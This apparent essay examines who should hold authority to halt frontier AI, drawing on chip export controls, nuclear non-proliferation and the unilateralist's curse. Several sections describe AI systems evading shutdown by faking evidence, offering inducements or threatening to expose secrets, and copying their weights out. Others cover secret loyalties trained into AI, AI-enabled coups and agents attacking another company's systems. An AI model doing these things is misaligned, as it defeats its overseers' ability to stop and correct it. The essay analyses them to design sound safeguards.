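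Bauschard also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. This seems to me the hardest question for Amodei, because a lead large enough to force concessions from China would also frighten it. China might respond by stealing models, spending more to catch up or, if Hendrycks and colleagues are right, sabotaging the American project. It would also have good reason to suspect that any agreement was designed to keep it in second place.

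The early history of atomic weapons is discouraging for the prospect of rival states agreeing to restrict AI. When the United States negotiated over atomic weapons in 1946, it was the only country that had them, the largest lead possible, and Stalin still refused its terms.

A supporter of Amodei's approach could point out that advanced chips are much harder for China to replace than uranium was for Stalin. Washington could therefore offer something Truman did not have, access to chips, in exchange for inspections and limits on training. This is a good reply if Washington is prepared to trade. But in the same interview, Bessent said China had ordered few of the chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own supply, so the offer may be worth less each year.

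The size of the American lead also limits how much of Amodei's extra year or two American companies could gain by slowing down on their own. If they were six months ahead, they could delay critical levels of capability by up to six months before China reached them first. For a delay of a year, China would have to agree to slow down as well, and the two governments haven't begun to negotiate about pace.

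## Is a single custodian needed, or could separate holders be enough?

Separate holders can be enough for some uses of leverage over AI. An electricity company can cut off a data centre without asking anyone. But a worldwide halt to frontier training fails if one capable developer continues, so it needs either a custodian or an agreement that every holder keeps. Other uses work as long as enough holders take part.

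### Everyone, enough or anyone

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described two ways people's separate efforts can combine into a shared good. A *weakest-link good* depends on the smallest contribution. If every family on an island maintains its own stretch of sea wall, the water comes in where the wall is lowest, however high the rest is. A *best-shot good* depends on the largest contribution. If several laboratories are looking for a vaccine that anyone may copy, one success is enough.

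A halt to frontier training is a weakest-link good, because the remaining danger depends on the developer that holds back least. Shutting down one data centre is a best-shot good. The difference has a large effect on the odds:

- If eight holders must all act and each has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance of success is about 43% (0.9⁸).
- If any six of the eight are enough, the chance is about 96%.
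- If any one of five holders can act and each has only a 20% chance of doing so, the chance is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

Five reluctant holders who can each act alone are therefore more likely to succeed than eight willing ones who must all agree.

These calculations assume that holders decide independently, which they won't after an event that frightens all of them. The table compares independent decisions with perfectly correlated ones, where either every holder acts or none does. Each holder's chance of acting is the same in both columns.

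| Situation | Independent decisions | Perfectly shared alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All eight must act, 90% each | 43% | 90% |
| Six of eight must act, 90% each | 96% | 90% |
| Any one of five can act, 20% each | 67% | 20% |

A shared alarm helps most when all the holders must act, but it does harm when one holder is enough. Extra holders are then useful only if they might act when the others don't, and a shared alarm makes that less likely.

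A real alarm would be imperfect. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a clear warning, and each holder is 99% likely to act with a warning and 54% likely to act without one. Each holder's overall chance of acting is still 90%, and the chance that all eight act is about 74%.

Separate holders can also all miss the same warning. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI did not know about it, and presumably neither did the owners of the machines, so having several switches gave little more protection than having one.

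People may also leave the job to someone else. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that people did this least with weakest-link goods and most with best-shot goods. If each of the five holders expected another to act, and its own chance of acting fell from 20% to 5% as a result, the chance that at least one acted would be 23%, barely more than the 20% chance with a single holder.

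People have a reason to do their part in maintaining a weakest-link good such as a sea wall, because a family that neglects its stretch floods its own house too. AI developers probably don't have the same incentive to stop training, because one that continues while its rivals stop may win the race.

### The cost of many switches

Mistakes become more likely as more holders can each stop an AI system alone, just as they do when several states can each sabotage a rival's AI project. If each of five holders independently has a 2% chance of wrongly stopping a system, the chance that at least one does is about 10% (1 − 0.98⁵). Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It can happen even if everyone is unselfish and unbiased, because people make different errors and the person who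 most overrates an action is most likely to take it.

In their model, an action has a true value, V, and each of N people sees V plus a random error. Each person acts if the result looks positive. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, the chance that somebody takes a harmful action is:

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person would wrongly act 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them does is about 50%, and with five it is 58%.

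The same calculation applies to building dangerous AI. If five developers could each build a system that would do more harm than good, one of them only has to underrate the danger for such a system to be built. Bostrom and colleagues also extend the unilateralist's curse to vetoes, where one person can block something that would benefit everyone. If a halt needs eight developers to agree, one overconfident developer can prevent it.

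"The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests that people share their evidence before acting, defer to a law or a majority vote, or require stronger evidence when others could also act. In one version of its model, a person who alone can act should do so whenever they estimate the value of acting to be above zero. When four people can each act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 1.

A simple safeguard would be to require two of the five holders to agree before stopping a model. If holders make errors independently, this would cut the chance of a wrongful stop from 10% to about 0.4%. It would also cut the chance of a justified stop from 67% to 26%, if each holder had a 20% chance of acting when it should. Requiring a second holder is worthwhile where a wrongful stop would do great harm, such as cutting power to a whole region, but is harder to justify for one model in one data centre,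 which staff can switch back on.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that many historical advances came from mavericks who acted despite opposition from most of their contemporaries. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that concession as evidence against Bostrom and colleagues' advice. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* objects more narrowly that the curse doesn't affect everyone who can act alone, because people who allow for their own fallibility hold back.

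Bostrom and colleagues reply that the unilateralist's curse may do some good where other pressures make people too reluctant to act. AI companies probably face such pressures. A cloud company that wrongly cuts off a large customer loses revenue and may face a lawsuit, while one that wrongly leaves a model running may never pay for the harm. When a stop is easy to reverse, letting several holders act independently is probably worth the extra mistakes.

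### Which uses need everyone?

The number of holders matters less than whether one can replace another. If a factory needs one machine from a Dutch company and a different machine from an American one, either company can stop the factory by refusing to sell. If both companies sell the same machine, both must refuse. The table sorts the main uses of leverage on that basis.

| Use of leverage | Who must act | Case |
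|---|---|---|
| Switching off a model in one data centre | The developer, the cloud company, the building's staff or the electricity supplier | Anyone |
| Slowing the growth of computing power | A supplier that nobody can replace, such as TSMC or ASML | Anyone |
| Making inspection a condition of supply | The makers of most leading chips | Enough |
| Pacing by agreement | The developers at or near the front | Enough |
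| Halting frontier training everywhere | All the leading developers, or the governments over them | Everyone |
| Stopping a model after its weights have spread | Everyone who runs a copy, or the owners of their machines | Everyone |

These categories can change. A pacing agreement can leave out a developer that is two years behind, but only until that developer catches up. Slowing the growth of computing power will require more holders once China can make its own version of ASML's machines.

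If a model copies itself to other computers, an emergency shutdown that any one holder could have carried out can, within hours, require all of them to act. The model is therefore easiest to stop while one holder can still do it alone, which is also when the evidence for stopping it is likely to be weakest.

### Three governments and the chip-making machines

Export controls on chip-making machines sold to China have seriously tested the claim that a few holders are enough. The five leading manufacturers, which have 80–85% of the world market, are based in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. No custodian had authority over the three governments, so each had to decide for itself.

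On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of the machines that make advanced chips. It had consulted its allies but acted alone, partly because Chinese companies were rushing to buy equipment before any controls arrived, and partly to show that it would bear the costs it was asking others to bear. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that China would probably have taken decades to replace the American machines by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

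The Dutch and Japanese feared, in turn, that foreign competitors would take their place if they left the Chinese market, according to The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China’s Access*. They agreed to join the American restrictions at a meeting on 27 January 2023 (Mayer Brown, *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports*, 2023), 16 weeks after the American rules came out. The governments published no text of the agreement, and some officials preferred to call it an "understanding".

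The three governments couldn't use the main international forum for such controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, because its rules change only by consensus and Russia had made clear it would veto any reform. The Dutch cabinet could instead use a European rule that lets a member state act alone when exports might help another country build nuclear weapons or missiles. Outside the forum, only the three governments had to agree, rather than every member.

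The understanding took longer to put into practice. A&O Shearman's *The Netherlands joins the U.S. in restricting semiconductor exports to China* reports that the Dutch government explained on 9 March how it would carry out the new controls. The government restricted three of ASML's better machines in late 2023, about a year after Washington acted.

### What leaked through

China spent $38 billion on equipment from the five manufacturers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee favours tighter controls, but its figures come from the companies. Much of the equipment was for ordinary chips, and the report doesn't accuse any manufacturer of breaking the law.

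The clearest leak was in deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which are one generation behind ASML's best. China bought 26% of those ASML sold in 2022 and 70% in 2024. When the Dutch restricted the newer models, Chinese orders for two of them fell to zero, but Chinese orders for an older model still on sale nearly tripled. Chinese factories can use that older model to make fairly advanced chips, though less efficiently.

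The allies also disagreed about which customers to refuse. From 2022 to 2024, sales by the three American manufacturers to companies then on US restriction lists fell by 56%, while sales to such companies by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron more than tripled.

A single custodian might not have stopped all of this, because the American controls had gaps too. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that between 2021 and 2024 one manufacturer applied for 196 licences to sell to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and its restricted affiliates. The Commerce Department approved 110 and refused 22. Lam Research, one of the three American manufacturers, sold about $900 million less to listed companies in 2024 than in 2023, but about $2 billion more to companies that Washington listed only later. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* adds that Nvidia kept selling China slightly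 slower chips that were nearly as good for training AI. Washington tightened its rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024 and January 2025.

One export control worked much better. In 2019 the Dutch government stopped licensing exports to China of ASML's best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and China has never received one. The committee also found that China's capacity to make advanced processors had grown only a little.

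A few separate holders were enough to slow China, but export controls worked best where only one holder had to act. For the EUV ban, one government had to block exports of one type of machine made by one company. The weaker controls depended on three governments agreeing about many machines and customers, and they agreed on less than the United States wanted.

Even that control is temporary. Reuters' *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025) reports that Chinese scientists in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The team included former ASML engineers, and StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors* reports that the team used parts from older ASML machines. The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but sources quoted in Asia Times think 2030 is more realistic. If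 either date is right, the Dutch refusal will have denied China EUV chips for roughly 9 to 11 years.

Congress is now trying to close the remaining gaps by forcing allies to go along. The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chip-making machines. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). This would make the United States something close to a custodian of the world's chip-making equipment, without its allies' consent.

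Five other European countries support the Dutch opposition to the bill, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed", and denied that Europe's controls leak. ASML's finance chief argues that tighter limits would only push Chinese companies to build their own machines faster. That is plausible, but in 2015, before any ban, China had already set a target of making its own EUV machines by 2030.

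*美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that, as of 5 December, members of Congress were trying to add the MATCH Act to the annual defence act and pass it before the year-end recess. More than four years after the first American rules, the three governments are still arguing about what the controls cover. The governments took 16 weeks to reach an understanding, which is fast for diplomacy but far too slow for an AI system that is already out of control. Since controls on machines work slowly, governments would have to impose them early in the window.

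### Nuclear weapons without a custodian

Governments have also limited the spread of nuclear weapons without putting anyone in charge. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might be able to make them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads a nuclear weapons programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy, explained in Asterisk in 2023 how this happened.

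The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. Serious negotiations began in 1965 and produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Countries that had the bomb promised not to share it, others promised not to acquire it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected civilian plants. But Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. France and China, which had the bomb, stayed out at first. So did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa.

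India's nuclear test in 1974 alarmed other countries into acting. The CIA predicted that ten more countries might follow. That same year, countries that exported nuclear equipment drew up a list of items that would require inspections and began meeting to coordinate their sales. The superpowers offered their allies protection and pressed them to give up nuclear ambitions. Later, the United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Each of these measures made building a bomb harder or riskier, or reduced the reasons to want one, and none of them needed every country's help.

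The system failed in several places. Israel had secretly built a bomb by 1967, and Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea acquired theirs after India's test, though South Africa later dismantled its six. Iraq ran a secret programme that inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991, because they had been visiting only the sites that Iraq declared. The treaty did much less to restrain the countries that already had the bomb. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them.

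Nuclear non-proliferation could work if enough states complied. Each new nuclear state made the world more dangerous, but the regime could survive a handful of failures, and most governments decided they were better off without the bomb. An AI agreement could tolerate similar failures if it aimed only to keep dangerous models away from most countries, but not if one developer might lose control of a system that nobody else could stop. An agreement that restrained only newcomers would leave out the leading companies, which are the most likely to build such a system.

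Robichaud draws the hopeful lesson that weak rules can become strong ones after enough warnings. In the nuclear case this took three decades. Governments could take that long under Lee's forecast that AI will still need people for about fifty years, but not under Cotra's forecast of less than ten.

Separate holders can move faster when they are few and the action is temporary. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. Bostrom and colleagues cite this moratorium as a way to lift the unilateralist's curse. It held until February 1975, when the scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California. But they were not deciding whether to stop an industry their employers depended on.

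Holders of leverage over AI could save time by agreeing beforehand what evidence they would all act on and how long the action would last. A chip maker, a cloud company and a developer could each prepare to suspend service on the same signal, such as an auditor's finding that a model had copied its weights out of a data centre. Their lawyers could settle the antitrust questions before an emergency, and their engineers could rehearse the shutdown. The United States and China could use their planned incident channel to agree on similar responses.

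## What would a single custodian put at risk?

A worldwide halt to frontier training may need a custodian, but a custodian could also order everyone else to stop training while continuing its own. Suppose a government ran 5% of the world's AI computing power and had the authority to shut down the other 95%. It could make itself the only remaining developer with one order, without building any new data centres.

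### How a custodian could seize power

Rulers have always needed other people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and tried to take over the government. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group that wants to seize power no longer has to persuade any. The report identifies three sources of danger:

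- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or company could deploy AI systems that obey only that person.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone could train a hidden allegiance into AI systems that appear to serve everyone, and those systems could pass it on when they help to build their successors.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have sole use of AI that is very good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

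Having a single custodian makes exclusive access much easier to get, because a halt that exempts the custodian's own systems would give it that access by law. If its inspectors can examine other developers' models, the custodian may also learn how to build better ones.

The custodian might gain influence without ever shutting anything down, because a newspaper or an opposition party that relied on AI would hesitate to anger an official who could switch that AI off. A power grab could also increase the risk of losing control of AI, since the plotters would have to use AI systems in place of people who might have stopped them.

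Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and to have outsiders test them for secret loyalties. They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to share powerful capabilities among several independent bodies. They advise against putting all advanced AI development into a single project unless other dangers make it necessary.

These safeguards suggest that any halt should cover the custodian's own systems, and that the custodian probably should not develop frontier AI at all. It would then depend on others for much of its expertise. The people best placed to adopt such rules are the ones the rules would restrain, so governments would have to write them before anyone had the power to refuse.

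### One person to deceive

An AI system trying to avoid a shutdown might have to influence only the custodian. It could fake evidence, offer something valuable or threaten to reveal a secret. It would only have to persuade the custodian to wait, and if it could copy itself to other computers within hours, a request for one more day of analysis might be enough.

Whether more decision-makers would help depends on how many of them have to act. Suppose an AI system has a 30% chance of talking any one person out of stopping it. With a single custodian, it avoids being stopped 30% of the time. If any of five people could stop it alone, it would have to persuade all five, and its chance would fall to about 0.2% (0.3⁵). But if eight people all had to agree to stop it, it would have to persuade only one, and its chance would rise to about 94% (1 − 0.7⁸). The fragility argument is therefore strong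 against a custodian for one data centre but weak against a custodian for a worldwide halt.

The American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons has a similar weakness, which Goldstein and Salib (2025) call a "single point of potential failure" in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. If someone killed the president, perhaps with AI-guided drones, the country might be less able to launch until it was clear who was in charge. The government could give more people the authority to launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. They warn that either change would make an accidental or rogue launch more likely.

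Sharing the authority to halt AI is less dangerous than sharing the authority to launch missiles, because a launch can't be reversed and a mistaken halt usually can. The default is also different. If the person with that authority dies, missiles stay where they are, while AI systems keep running.

A government could change that default by requiring large training runs to have a permit that the custodian must renew every few days. If the custodian became unable to act, training would stop without anyone having to order it. But the custodian could then ruin a developer by ignoring its renewal requests.

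A sole decider can also act on bad information. In November 1979, American warning computers reported a training exercise as a Soviet missile attack. By one account, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to telephone President Jimmy Carter when he learned the alarm was false. Carter would have had only minutes to decide. A custodian of leverage over AI would often have longer, but the evidence would probably be harder to check than a radar reading, and some of it would come from AI systems.

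### Should AI executives set the pace?

In 2026 some of the most vocal advocates of limits on AI were executives of companies that sold it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist David Karpf (2026) accepts that the worries of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are sincere, but thinks they come second to business. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion, and Amodei's worries did not lead him to delay the sale.

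Karpf's most specific criticism is of the outside evaluators Amodei wants inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside some banks. But banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators, since he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators paid a fifth as much as their colleagues would eventually apply for jobs at the company, and matching those salaries would mean taking money from people with a stake in its success. He thinks a closer precedent is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

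*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the alternative, in which government acts as the industry's adversary. If companies were liable whenever their products hacked websites, and officials enforced the rules strictly, the companies would slow down on their own to avoid ruinous fines.

Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In the essay Karpf was criticising, Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies and wrote that society "must have a say" in how people use AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei went further in November and outlined legislation, because he thought only a law would make every company comply.

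But a legal mandate doesn't settle who writes the law, and Anthropic's draft bill would have let developers pay their evaluators. Outside evaluators have since begun work at Anthropic, according to Amodei. A good test of Karpf's criticism will be whether the evaluators publish something that damages the company and keep their access afterwards.

### Sacks and "regulatory capture"

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, criticizes Amodei from the opposite side. He says developers are responsible for making AI safe, and he told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told the two companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree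 not to. He thought they should stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability.

Such an agreement could break antitrust law, so Sacks was recommending a deal while refusing the legal protection it might need.

After Amodei's November essay, Sacks called the proposed legislation "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that "big labs can absorb" its fixed costs and that the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If complying cost $20 million a year, for example, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend all of it.

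How well this argument works depends on which models a law covers. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt almost every start-up because it covers only expensive systems that already earn a lot of money. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. That worry is fair, but it strengthens Sacks's complaint, because a law that covered small models would impose its costs on small companies, though exempting those models would miss part of the danger.

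Karpf and Sacks both want to rely more on liability, although Karpf also wants strict regulation. Amodei would keep liability too, and says obeying a safety law shouldn't protect a company from being sued, but he thinks liability is not enough by itself. Mowshowitz agrees, because the incentives "do not line up". A company can't pay more than it has, so a company worth $1 trillion that caused a $10 trillion disaster would bear at most a tenth of the cost. A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit.

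The European Union is using both liability and regulation. From 9 December 2026, it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims won't have to prove negligence. The European Commission can also order a model off the market.

Noah (2026) argues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that AI needs regulation, but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it. A single custodian would make it harder to keep them from doing so, because companies would have only one office to lobby, and that office would need their engineers to explain the technology. Many people abroad also wouldn't accept an American custodian's authority, since about 96% of the world's population lives outside the United States and couldn't vote its government out.

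### Why have a custodian anyway?

*Should AI Be Open?* (Scott Alexander, 2015) gave an early argument for concentrating control. OpenAI had just started, and its founders wanted to make AI available to everyone so that no single person or company could dominate. Alexander imagined people in the 1920s who were so afraid of an atomic dictator that they sent every household instructions for making a bomb from car parts. In his story, a bomb built slightly wrong would destroy half the world, and someone made that mistake within a week. Sharing a dangerous technology protects people from a tyrant, but it also lets the most careless person set the pace for everyone.

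Alexander was less worried about abuse. He thought a government would break up a company that became too powerful, and he pointed out that the United States mostly didn't press its advantage when it alone had the atomic bomb. Neither point is very reassuring about a government custodian. No higher authority could break up a government. Truman held back in large part because his stockpile was small and he disliked the weapon. An atomic bomb is also of little use for watching or policing a country's own citizens, while AI could be very good at both.

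A simple calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Let p be the chance of an AI disaster without a custodian, r the share of that risk a custodian would remove, a the chance that it would abuse its power, and h how bad the abuse would be compared with the disaster. A custodian is worth having if:

p × r > a × h

Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 10%, a custodian would halve it, and the custodian abusing its power would be half as bad as the disaster. The custodian is then worth having if the chance of abuse is below 10%. If the chance of disaster is only 1%, the limit falls to 1%, and few political offices could meet that standard. People who disagree about whether to have a custodian may therefore trust governments equally but differ on how dangerous AI is.

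Refusing to appoint a custodian also doesn't guarantee that power stays divided. If one developer gets far enough ahead, it may gain the power to stop the others, with no court, time limit or election to restrain it. Somebody still has to judge whether it is safe to continue. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with each company proving its safeguards before it crosses the next limit. Neither they nor their rivals would be good judges of that proof.

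### Dividing the authority to stop AI

Governments have several ways to let someone act quickly without giving that person unlimited power. The delays in the table are rough guesses.

| Design | Delay before a stop | Risk it mainly reduces | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decider, with other people holding the switches | Minutes to hours | Abuse, because operators can refuse an illegal order | The decider makes an honest mistake or never acts |
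| Several keys | Minutes with practice, longer if the keyholders disagree | Deception, pressure or the loss of one person | All the keyholders trust the same bad information |
| Time-limited orders | None | Long-lasting abuse or error | The order expires before the danger has passed |
| Court review afterwards | None | Illegal or arbitrary orders | A company suffers while it waits for a ruling |

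Truman had the first arrangement when the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held the US atomic bombs. An AI custodian could likewise give orders to electricity and cloud companies whose staff didn't work for it. This protects against abuse only if people operate the switches, because people can refuse an order. A government that automated the switches to save time would remove that protection, which Davidson and colleagues fear losing.

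Requiring several keys protects against a bad decision only if the keyholders judge the decision itself. Two American officers must act together to launch a land-based missile, but they check only that the order is genuine, so the rule stops a rogue officer but not a president who has made a mistake.

The number of keys also matters. Suppose each keyholder has a 5% chance of being under someone else's control and a 90% chance of answering the phone within ten minutes.

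| Keys needed | Outsiders can force a stop | Outsiders can block a stop | Enough keyholders answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% | 97% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14% | 73% |

Requiring two of three keyholders to agree beats a single decider in every column, even speed, because one keyholder can be asleep or on a plane without holding up the other two. These figures assume the keyholders are independent. Three officials who read the same briefing, or ask the same AI model for advice, would be much easier to mislead together. They would also need time to discuss a doubtful case.

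In emergencies the Roman Republic appointed a dictator for up to six months, and this time limit mostly worked for about three centuries. Then Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar took it for life in 44 BC. Time limits are also weak when the person who gave the order can renew it. An American national emergency expires after a year unless the president extends it. Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents extended it every year for more than four decades. A different body should decide whether to renew a halt. It would need to start work early, since otherwise a developer could just wait for the order to expire.

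The best-known example of court review after the fact also involves Truman. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, he ordered the government to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The order took effect at once, and the owners waited 55 days before the Supreme Court ruled on 2 June that he had no authority to issue it. He then returned the mills. An AI company only a few months ahead of its rivals could lose most of its lead in that time. Judges may also defer to the government in an emergency, as the Supreme Court did in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), when it upheld an order excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

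A government could combine these designs. Two of three keyholders could order a two-week halt, independent operators would carry it out, a court would review it, and the legislature would decide whether to extend it. This would take perhaps an hour longer than a single decider would.

These safeguards work better against a custodian who does too much than against one who does nothing. A court can overturn an order, but if a developer has bribed or frightened the keyholders into inaction, the court may have no order to review. One remedy is to let any keyholder stop a model alone for a day, but require a second keyholder's agreement to extend or repeat the stop. This would allow more mistaken stops, because each keyholder could act alone, but each would last only a day. An AI system trying to keep running would have to win over all three keyholders before any of them stopped it.
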